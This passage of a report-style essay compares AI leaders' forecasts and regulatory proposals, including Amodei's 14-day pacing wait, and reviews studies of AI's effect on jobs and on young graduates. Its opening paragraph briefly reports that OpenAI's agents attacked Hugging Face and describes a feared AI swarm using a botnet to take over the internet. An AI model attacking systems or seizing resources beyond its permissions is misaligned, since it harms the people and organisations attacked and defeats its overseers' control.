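The other reason was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Because milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, he did not treat the attack as one company's failure.

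Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei expected progress to "still seem fast" under the plan, and thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

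In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on recursive self-improvement and slower development at the frontier. He still opposed a complete halt because he thought that it was infeasible, that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and that companies could build it safely.

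The essay also announced what Anthropic would do without a law. The company would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. It had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that staff had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse. More than 100 technical staff were moving to safety and security work.

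### Whether 14 days is enough

Amodei wanted the law to impose a much longer wait, of 60 to 90 days at first. The difference appalled the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. After the September essay, he had compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 50 when he ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85. He reasoned that if Anthropic were to lose control of its AI after six more generations of models, six waits of 14 days would delay that by only 84 days.

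By the same calculation, six of the longer waits, at 60 to 90 days each, would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra year or two that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk. The voluntary wait is therefore far too short by his own standard, even with the six-week delay added. He calls the voluntary wait an experiment and a first small step, and says it may get longer.

A fixed wait slows development proportionally more if AI starts to improve itself very quickly. If a new generation takes six months, waiting 14 days adds about 8 percent. If it takes two weeks, the wait doubles the time. When each generation has to help build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, while a wait of 60 to 90 days allows only four to six. The rule would stop self-improvement from accelerating without limit. But few people could keep up with 26 generations a year, and Anthropic can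 continue using its previous model for research during each wait.

Amodei won't adopt the longer wait on his own because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. The Straits Times also pointed to pressure from investors, since Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time that month. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. Whether a company should stop alone depends largely on whether it would persuade the others to stop or just lose its influence over them.

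Amodei hopes to influence other companies through what he calls a race to the top. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked this but objected that a company has to stay near the front to influence others, which encourages them to race to superintelligence too. He also thought Amodei asserted, without really arguing, that enough care could make the risks very small. Recruitment seems a good way to spread practices that are easy to adopt, but a rival is less likely to copy one that delays it by months.

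### Hassabis and the ten-times revolution

Demis Hassabis co-founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind. In August 2026 he stopped running it day to day and became its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026).

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis expected AI to have perhaps ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. Ten times as much change in a tenth of the time is a hundred times the rate of change. It is hard to see how daily life could feel "surprisingly constant" at that rate, but Hassabis sounds hopeful and looks forward to a golden age of scientific discovery.

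Hassabis and Altman have both used the word "singularity", but for nearly opposite purposes. Altman used it to argue that people were already living through one quite comfortably. Hassabis told Axios in *DeepMind CEO* (2026) that he chose the phrase "foothills of the singularity" partly to provoke governments and economists into preparing. He complained that his economist friends were still not taking AI seriously enough and called the coming year of AI agents "a little bit like a practice run" for AGI.

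Hassabis now expects AGI sooner than he did in May. In that May interview he expected it around 2030, or possibly in 2029. By October he expected it within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). His standard for AGI is high. For example, a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 should be able to work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

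Hassabis and Amodei both want the US government to oversee frontier AI. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), they differ mainly over who would hold the authority. Amodei wants regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the government able to block a dangerous release. Hassabis prefers an industry self-regulatory body under federal oversight, like the one for American stockbrokers. Under his plan, companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the tests could become compulsory once they had proved reliable. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if necessary.

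In October Hassabis said that wrong regulation was worse than none, but he also warned of a serious security incident within about two years unless companies and governments raised their standards. These remarks are consistent if he fears badly designed rules more than regulation itself. He took a similar position on December 1. *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that he shared British prime minister Andy Burnham's statement that people must always remain in control of AI, and added that human oversight and adaptable safety standards were essential.

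### Musk, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and LeCun

The other leaders' best-known forecasts mostly date from 2024 to early 2026, before the summer when Amodei thinks progress sped up. Some of those leaders may have changed their minds since.

At Davos in January 2026, Elon Musk said AI might be smarter than any person by the end of 2026 or 2027, and smarter than all people combined by about 2031. Two months earlier, he had predicted that work would become optional within 10 to 20 years. This could easily be the economy that worries Amodei, in which employers no longer need most people. Musk emphasizes the leisure, while Amodei asks how people would live without wages and what would give their lives purpose.

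Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman told the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI would automate most office tasks within 12 to 18 months. That would not necessarily eliminate most office jobs, because employers may keep workers whose tasks have changed. In late 2025 he called for a "humanist superintelligence" that would serve people and have limits on what it could do.

His chief executive, Satya Nadella, measures AI progress by economic growth. In a February 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he dismissed companies' announcements that they had reached AGI and said the benchmark should be a world economy growing at 10 percent a year. At that rate output doubles about every seven years, which is too slow to meet Christiano's test for a "slow" takeoff. Nadella also thought the law would limit the use of AI, because a company can't use it for serious work unless a person is legally responsible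 for the results. He and Suleyman could both be right if AI becomes able to do most office tasks long before businesses allow it to.

The view closest to Altman's is that of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. In a public letter in July 2025, he wrote that AI systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was in sight. He expected people to spend less time using productivity software and more time creating and connecting with each other. He wanted everyone to have a personal superintelligence to pursue their own goals, and contrasted this with a future in which a central system does all the valuable work and people live on its output.

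Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used for AI, said in Paris in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. Huang expects every job to change and some to disappear, but he thinks companies that become more productive will have more ideas and hire people to pursue them. Amodei would reply that AI could do the new work as well. A good test is whether the companies that use AI most heavily add staff as their sales grow, particularly in entry-level jobs.

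Yann LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 to start his own company, expects gradual progress because he thinks language models don't understand the physical world well enough and researchers will need several new ideas. He argued on a podcast in 2024 that human-level AI would not arrive as a single event. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make it harder to argue that language models are so limited, but proving theorems is a poor test of whether they understand the physical world.

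### What drives the disagreement

Views about recursive self-improvement explain much of the difference in urgency. Amodei's wish for more time makes sense if AI can soon build better AI with little human help. In May, Hassabis saw only "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents were making engineers more productive. Constantin reports that by late November, Google DeepMind was crediting self-improvement for the large gains in its Gemini models. LeCun could accept all of this and still be unworried, because he thinks improving this kind of system will not lead to superintelligence, however fast it happens.

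Leaders who agree about the technology can still disagree about how quickly it will spread. Nadella expects law and business practice to determine the pace, while Amodei expects AI to weaken those obstacles.

These leaders also count different things as disruption, so they could agree on the facts and still describe the transition differently. Suppose AI takes over most of an accountant's work, and she finds a job that pays a third less. In Huang's terms, one job has changed and another has appeared. Altman might point out that she still loves her family. Amodei would see someone who needs wage insurance.

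Their companies' interests may influence them too. A slowdown could reduce Nvidia's chip sales, and Microsoft sells AI to businesses that want to stay in charge of it. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to protect its lead or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. That month Anthropic had also asked AI companies to create a way to slow or pause together, with compliance checks, in case AI began to improve itself faster than society could manage (The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*). Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares only days earlier, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

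It isn't clear whether that interest encourages warnings or discourages them. Warnings can make a product seem powerful, but they can also frighten investors, who don't usually want a company to delay its next model. A motive also wouldn't show that anyone is wrong. Huang could be right about hiring even though he sells chips, and Amodei could be right about the danger even if the warnings help Anthropic. Decisions that require sacrifice are better evidence of what leaders believe than their essays are. A six-week delay suggests that Amodei takes the risk seriously, and the choice of 14 days over 60 shows how much he is willing to give up while his rivals continue.

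## How people have experienced AI since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, exactly four years before Altman and Amodei both called for limits. Those years are the first real evidence on whether the arrival of advanced AI feels gradual and normal. It seems to have felt that way for most people so far, but the change has been abrupt for some groups, especially people looking for a first office job.

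### Everyday use

*How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, tracks the chatbot's use from its launch to July 2025, by which time about a tenth of the world's adults used it. The team, mostly from OpenAI, protected users' privacy by having software sort 1.5 million conversations by topic. OpenAI reports that people mostly wanted everyday help, such as information and practical guidance. According to the Fuqua School of Business's *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?*, 700 million people sent more than 18 billion messages a week. That averages fewer than four messages per person a day.

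Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe and help with an email still spends the day much as before. OpenAI's prediction about daily life fits this kind of use well.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from Pew Research Center's February survey of 5,119 American adults. About half used chatbots, roughly a quarter used them every day, and only 4 percent used them almost constantly. Among the half who never used one, about seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year, and six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason.

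Six in ten adults read the AI summaries above search results, so at least roughly one in ten adults reads them without ever using a chatbot. People who encounter AI this way may hardly notice that anything has changed.

### What people say about their own lives and about society

In the February survey, three in ten adults, or roughly six in ten chatbot users, said chatbots helped with productivity, and 5 percent said they hurt it. On happiness and relationships, the most common answer was that chatbots neither helped nor hurt. No survey has come much closer to testing Altman's forecast, and the answers support it.

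People were more pessimistic about the future. Forty percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 31 percent expected a negative effect on themselves. About a quarter expected to benefit personally.

The two answers are consistent. If everyone believed that AI would ruin one career in five, most people could reasonably expect to be fine themselves and still think society would suffer. But people know their own lives directly and society mostly through the news, so some of the difference may come from what they read. Unfamiliarity with AI can't fully explain the pessimism, because adults under 30 use chatbots more than older people do and are more pessimistic on both questions.

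About two thirds of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, and only 2 percent thought it was advancing too slowly. Many Americans therefore seem to find their own lives fairly normal but AI's progress far from gradual. Altman predicted that the transition would feel both gradual and normal, and so far only the prediction of normality has clearly come true.

Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* comes from a separate yearly series on whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022, then jumped to 52 percent in 2023, as ChatGPT spread. It has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. The latest survey, in June 2026, had 3,488 participants and a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points (Pew Research Center, 2026), so the rise from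 50 percent in 2025 to 52 percent could be chance.

Among young adults, concern about AI has kept rising since 2023 while excitement has dropped. Getting used to AI would not explain this on its own, because it should have made concern fade. People may well have stopped being amazed by what chatbots do without feeling any better about where AI is heading.

American opinion is also a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) note in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that concern about AI is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew has surveyed.

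### Young workers in American payroll records

Surveys can miss people whose lives AI has changed without their knowing it, such as an applicant for a job that a company decided not to fill. Payroll records can show whether such jobs are disappearing.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used monthly records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The records covered between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning roughly how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. They then compared how employment had changed since November 2022 for workers of different ages in each group.

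Overall employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. The researchers found no sign of widespread job losses from AI.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent between 2022 and 2026 in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89/110 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

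The gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, with little sign that more of them were leaving or losing their jobs. It was largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Pay hardly changed. In occupations where AI mostly assists people, employment was flat or rising.

By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. The gap can grow even if AI's effect on hiring stays the same, because a lower rate of hiring takes years to show up fully in the number of people employed. Suppose everyone in an occupation starts at 22, and employers cut hiring by a fifth in November 2022 and keep it at that level. After one year, the occupation has a fifth fewer 22-year-olds, so employment among workers aged 22 to 25 is 5 percent lower. It is 10 percent lower after two years and 20 percent lower after four, when the gap stops growing. This simple model gives a gap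 of about 13 percent in July 2025 and 18 percent in June 2026, close to the real figures. A gap much larger than 20 percent in 2027 would be better evidence that employers are still reducing hiring.

*No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the researchers' summary of the results, gives several reasons for caution. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Some of the difference between occupations also appeared before people widely used generative AI. The researchers therefore say their findings describe what happened to young workers, and they do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

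### Danish workplaces with and without chatbots

A Danish study allows a more direct comparison because it identified which workers and employers had adopted AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. Their late-2024 survey received responses from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to government records of each person's monthly earnings and hours.

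They used a method called difference-in-differences. If A₁ and A₂ are the average earnings of people who adopted chatbots, before and after the technology arrived, and N₁ and N₂ are the same averages for people who didn't, the estimated effect is

(A₂ − A₁) − (N₂ − N₁)

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as inflation or a recession.

Two years after ChatGPT's launch, the estimated effects of chatbots on earnings and hours were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. They were no bigger for people who used chatbots every day or who reported large gains in productivity. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and lost workers, including young ones, at about the same rates as workplaces that didn't.

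People's work did change. Eighty-five percent of chatbot users said they spent the time saved on other tasks. Where employers actively promoted chatbots, about 17 percent of users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI's output, compared with about 8 percent elsewhere. Adopters were also more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of adopters who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but too few switched to change the average. People ready to switch occupations may also be more likely to try chatbots, so chatbots may not explain their success.

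For most of these Danish workers, the first two years closely matched the transition Altman describes. They learned a new tool, rearranged some of their tasks and earned the same pay. But the records end in December 2024, before AI agents could reliably do long pieces of work, so they are weak evidence about 2026.

### The missing white-collar jobs

The American research groups Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US took a third approach in November 2026, comparing white-collar employment with its own past. They extended the 2005–2019 trend up to the present, which gave about 33.4 million white-collar jobs (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The actual number was about 31.9 million, or 1.5 million fewer.

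White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The two groups attributed the decline to people "not being hired in the first place". In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was also 3 to 8 percent lower than usual in industries that use a lot of AI, but it hardly changed across the broader economy.

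The figure of 1.5 million depends heavily on the trend line. The gap is about 4.5 percent of the expected total, so it would disappear if expected growth in white-collar employment after 2019 were about two thirds of a percentage point lower each year. The fall of 700,000 doesn't depend on a trend line and is probably the more reliable finding. The groups caution that high interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

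RAISE US was founded to help workers adapt to AI, which gives it some reason to emphasize the problem. But its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). It is hard to guess which way these interests would push the estimate.

### How all three findings can be true

The three studies make different comparisons, which may be why they seem to disagree. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compare occupations, Humlum and Vestergaard compare workplaces within the same occupations, and the Burning Glass report compares the present with a projection.

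Suppose all the employers in an occupation expect AI to do junior work soon, and all of them, including those that have not yet adopted AI, hire a fifth fewer graduates. The American payroll records would show a gap between exposed and unexposed jobs, and total office employment would fall below its old trend. But the Danish method would show no effect, because it subtracts the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters, and the two would be equal.

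None of the three studies can prove that AI affected hiring. Companies may have stopped hiring juniors because they had hired too many office workers in 2021 and interest rates then rose. If the occupations affected happened to be the ones most exposed to AI, all three studies would get the same results even if AI had no effect. Proving that AI is the cause would require something closer to an experiment, such as giving AI tools to some employers at random and tracking their hiring for several years.

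Other evidence helps a little in choosing between the two explanations. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and his colleagues argue that interest rates affect employment overall but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more in exposed jobs. They also note that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. This second argument is weaker than it sounds, because a gap caused by reduced hiring keeps growing for years unless hiring recovers. Their finding that the losses are concentrated where AI automates tasks is harder to explain without AI.

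The best contrary evidence comes from Denmark, where young people's employment in exposed occupations also fell, but workplaces that had adopted chatbots did not account for the decline. This weakens the simplest explanation, that firms buy chatbots and then stop hiring juniors. AI probably explains part of the American gap, but nobody knows how much.

### The economy in late 2026

National figures show little of this. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026. Amodei's forecast of 10 to 20 percent still has time to come true, but there is no sign of that yet.

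The low unemployment rate is less reassuring than it looks, because it leaves out anyone who isn't looking for work. A graduate who stops looking and goes back to college doesn't raise it. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, and the labor force had shrunk by a million people over the year. One economist Rainey quotes still called the report "awesomely strong", because he thinks most people who want jobs already have them. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) cites high interest rates and inflation as reasons for employers' caution.

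Productivity, or output per hour of work, should eventually grow faster if AI is making people much more effective. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that it grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, which would be remarkable if it lasted. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* puts growth over the full year at 2.1 percent, so the other three quarters averaged about 1.6 percent. The full-year figure is barely above the average of recent decades, which is about 1.9 percent.

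Wages rose by 3 percent over the year and prices by 3.7 percent. Grocery prices may have changed a typical household's daily life more in 2026 than AI did.

### People looking for a first job

New graduates have had a much harder time than one would expect from the national figures. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) scored each college major by how exposed to AI its graduates' usual occupations were. It then compared graduates' employment and earnings before and after language models became widely available in late 2022.

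In the majors most exposed to AI, new graduates' initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13 percent, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying sectors, according to the Census Bureau's page on *Graduating into Disruption* (2026). In *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, Palmer (2026) compares this to graduating into a major recession and says computer science graduates are among the worst affected.

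The University of Minnesota Duluth's *You've got your degree–now what?* cites Federal Reserve Bank of New York data showing that young graduates have had a higher unemployment rate than workers in general since 2022, which used to be uncommon. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that exposure to AI does not appear to be causing the weak market for young graduates. It also reports that a smaller share of them work in jobs that don't need a degree than in 2017 or the years after the 2008 financial crisis.

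AI seems to be changing some students' career plans before they enter the job market. Axios' *The big college major rethink* (2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American students by the software company Superhuman, in which 69 percent worried that AI would make it harder to find a job and 22 percent had changed their major or concentration because of concerns about the job market. Superhuman sells AI writing tools, so it isn't an ideal source, and students may worry about the job market for other reasons. But Fortune (2026) also describes a Goldman Sachs analysis suggesting that students may be leaving fields exposed to AI faster than the few years such shifts usually take.

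### Programmers

Whether AI has helped or hurt a programmer seems to depend largely on age. The November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* found that young software developers were among the groups hit hardest. Experienced engineers were learning to supervise agents, as Jarred Sumner did when he moved Bun to another language. They kept their jobs, but after a year or two they may have been writing very little code themselves.

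The share of workers aged 21 to 25 at large public technology companies fell from 15.0 percent in January 2023 to 6.8 percent in July 2025, according to data that ABC 17 News published on more than 120,000 employees.

Most of this decline in young workers' share of staff could have come from aging rather than layoffs. The age group spans five years, so if a company neither hired nor fired anyone in it for two and a half years, about half of its members would turn 26. Their share of an otherwise unchanged staff would fall from 15.0 to about 7.5 percent. People already working there might notice only that new colleagues had stopped arriving, while applicants would find almost no openings. Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic, so they might have cut back even without AI.

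### Mathematicians in the autumn of 2026

The change came within weeks for mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a long-sought algorithm in November and wrote that AI had generated the main ideas. Their part was to check the result and make it simpler and clearer.

Scott Aaronson described that week's results in a blog post on November 25. He thought one of them, an AI-assisted paper on quantum interactive proofs, would have been a top result of 2025, yet within days he had almost forgotten it. Wonders had become routine, as Altman predicted, but the autumn hardly felt normal to Aaronson, who had titled an October post "The Mathocalypse".

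The growing number of papers also changed how researchers publish. On October 1, arXiv, the website where mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists post papers before journals review them, limited each person to two submissions a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, the site called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more thin papers on narrow subjects. Times Higher Education reported that submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, despite the limit.

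### An average that hides sharp changes

A sharp change in a small group barely affects the overall figure. Suppose an economy has 1,000 workers, of whom 30 are young and in jobs exposed to AI. An 11 percent fall in their number would eliminate about three jobs, or 0.3 percent of the total. The rest of the economy would replace those jobs in less than three months at the rate employment grew in the ADP records. Someone who looked only at total employment would reasonably conclude that nothing had happened.

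Some people's prospects have improved as well. Rainey reports that manufacturers added 13,000 jobs in November, helped by the enormous investment in AI. In September, the *Wall Street Journal* described one of the best job markets in years for Americans without college degrees, according to a headline listed on Burning Glass Institute's *In the news*. A machinist might be working overtime on parts for data centers while his daughter, who has a computer science degree, can't get an interview, so the family's employment prospects may not have changed much on average.

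"Not much has changed" is therefore a fair description of most people's lives since 2022, but not of what happened to people in the positions most exposed to AI. This isn't a failure of Altman's forecast, since he always expected some kinds of jobs to disappear. But he also expected people to adapt, which is harder for someone who can't get a first job. They miss out on both the pay and the training that would have made them an experienced worker, and experienced workers are the group AI has so far not affected.

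### Whether the next four years will be as calm

The first four years have been calm, but that is weak evidence about the next four. Half of American adults still don't use chatbots, and most users turn to them for small tasks, so most people's experience so far is only a mild test of the forecast. AI has also changed faster than researchers can collect data about it. The Danish records stop at the end of 2024 and the American payroll records in June 2026, before the summer when Amodei thinks progress sped up.

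The shortage of junior jobs, whatever its cause, may also create problems later. Employers that hired few 22-year-olds in 2023 will have few 30-year-olds with eight years' experience in 2031. Employers may not mind if AI can do experienced people's work by then, but otherwise they will be short of the people they need to supervise it.

The calm could still last. Young workers are a small part of the labor force, employers may start hiring juniors again when interest rates fall, and other occupations may turn out to be harder to automate than programming. The most useful warning sign would be experienced workers starting to lose their jobs, because many more people would then know someone affected, whereas employers can avoid hiring a graduate without anyone in the office noticing.

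## Whether calm predictions reduce alarm and delay regulation

People who feel that little has happened may also feel that governments can wait to regulate AI. Critics of the gradual-transition prediction accuse AI leaders of encouraging this attitude. They argue that calm forecasts make the public worry less, which reduces the pressure on politicians and delays regulation.

The effects of the steps in such a chain multiply, so one weak step makes the total effect small. If a calm forecast lowers the share of worried voters by 4 percentage points, and Congress acts a month later for every 10-point drop, the forecast delays the law by about twelve days. But a forecast that persuaded a few key senators directly could delay a law by years without changing public opinion.

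### What readers thought Altman was doing

Zvi Mowshowitz critiqued "The Gentle Singularity" almost line by line and found it hard not to read it as a message that everything would be fine, "so don't regulate me". When Altman wrote that most of "us" were already pretty used to living with incredible digital intelligence, Mowshowitz asked who "us" was and argued that people were mostly ignoring what the models could do rather than being used to it. He answered the claim that people can adapt to almost anything by saying that nobody adapts to decapitation, and that people can't adapt their way into competing with something sufficiently more capable than they are. He also complained that Altman urged the world to start a conversation about the limits on AI and then avoided having it.

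Mowshowitz is right about what Altman left out, but "don't regulate me" is Mowshowitz's paraphrase. Altman wrote that society has to decide the broad bounds within which people use AI, and he didn't ask for lighter rules. Mowshowitz also suggested an innocent reason for some of Altman's vagueness. When the writer Matt Yglesias wished that Altman would name the new policies a richer world could afford, Mowshowitz answered that anyone who names a painful tradeoff before it becomes unavoidable invites attacks and gains nothing.

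James Pethokoukis, who writes the newsletter Faster, Please, saw the same intention but minded it much less. In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, he called the essay a "strategically-timed counternarrative to mounting AI anxiety". Amodei had just warned of mass unemployment, and a Pew study had found that only 17 percent of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56 percent of experts. Pethokoukis thought Altman's presentation of superintelligence as inevitable but incremental made radical change easier to accept, so that "resistance dissolves". But he was inclined to believe the forecast, because important technologies have usually taken a long time to move from the laboratory to the market.

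James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argued that alarm delays regulation, at least of the harms AI already does. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay for the magazine Noema, he wrote that executives who predict catastrophe make themselves look like humanity's indispensable guardians. In his account, governments then set up task forces on hypothetical future systems while software tracks the movements of warehouse workers under outdated labor laws.

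Critics have called both calm and alarmed statements self-serving. When Altman asked for limits on superintelligence in November 2026, Landymore (2026) remarked in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that it was a pity nobody was in a position to do something about it. If self-interest can explain every message, it can't show which ones are misleading. OpenAI would have had a reason to publish a calm forecast whether or not it was true.

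### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's requests to governments are better evidence than its motives. Its November 2025 post contains both a calm forecast and a request for light regulation. OpenAI described two schools of thought, one of which holds that AI is a "normal technology" that will progress like the printing press or the internet, so that people have a chance to adapt and the usual tools of public policy work. OpenAI thought this roughly described AI at "around today's capability levels". It wanted minimal additional regulation for most developers and almost all uses of AI, and it particularly opposed a "50-state patchwork" of laws.

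The other school of thought expects superintelligence to develop and spread faster than anything people have seen. OpenAI doubted that typical regulation could do much in that case either. It proposed working closely with the executive branch and with agencies in several countries, especially on bioterrorism and self-improving AI.

Together, these answers give little reason for new legislation, because existing law is nearly enough if AI is normal and ordinary law won't help much if it isn't. This is convenient for an AI company, though each view is respectable, and OpenAI also asked for other kinds of oversight in its post: public accountability in proportion to what AI can do, safety standards shared among the leading companies, and regular reporting on AI's effects. It based its request for light rules on how capable AI was in 2025, not on its prediction that daily life would feel constant,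 so someone could reject the prediction and still accept the request.

The word "today" is a bigger problem, because it can apply to each new generation of models. In the same post, OpenAI described systems that could beat the smartest people in some of the hardest intellectual competitions and that seemed closer to 80 than to 20 percent of the way to an AI researcher. Two and a half years earlier, in "Governance of superintelligence", it had also written that the risks of "today's systems" were in line with those of other internet technologies. The models of 2025 were far more capable than those of early 2023, yet OpenAI put both in the same category. If every generation counts as normal at release, the light rules will last until one plainly isn't normal, and Congress may then take longer to pass a law than companies take to train the next model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about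 eight months after the 2025 post appeared.

In 2023, OpenAI had proposed much stricter oversight of AI more capable than today's. It called for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, to cover any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. The new authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether companies met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed their models. Altman and his co-authors also suggested an agreement to limit how much frontier AI could improve each year. By November 2025, OpenAI was proposing cooperation with the executive branch instead of inspections, and it treated whether the field should slow down as an open question instead of suggesting an annual limit.

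Altman's Senate testimony changed in the same direction. In May 2023, he told a Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to grant and revoke licenses for AI above a certain scale of capability. In May 2025, he told the Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful models would be disastrous, and he favored a single light-touch federal framework. He published "The Gentle Singularity" a month later.

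Altman changed his position on licensing before he published the essay, so the essay can't explain the change. He may have written it partly to support the new position, or something else may explain both, such as competition with China or a new president who disliked regulation. In either case, he made his argument to the senators in person and didn't have to calm the public first.

### Experiments on messages about AI

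Researchers have mostly tested frightening messages. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, examined a worry similar to O'Sullivan's, that talk of extinction makes people care less about the damage AI is already doing. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the stories differed in content but not in tone. Each participant read either five items on one subject (existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits) or nothing.

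The items about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February experiment and by 0.25 in June. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31, which could be chance after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the May experiment, people who had read about extinction rated how much immediate harms would matter 0.42 points lower out of ten, but there was no such drop in the larger June experiment. Participants rated AI as more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

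These results count against the idea that alarm distracts ordinary readers. They don't settle O'Sullivan's complaint about where governments direct their attention, which a headline experiment can't measure. Five frightening news items moved beliefs by about 7 percent of the scale's range, so one reassuring essay would probably not do much more. The items about benefits were closer to a calm message, but a story about what AI can do for medicine doesn't forecast how quickly life will change.

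The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang addressed the question more directly in a survey of 2,440 American adults, which UC Merced described in *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), an announcement of their article. Each of three groups read a different date for the arrival of human-level AI (2026, 2030 or 2060). If calm messages work by making change seem distant, the 2060 group should have worried less about their jobs and wanted less government help than the other groups.

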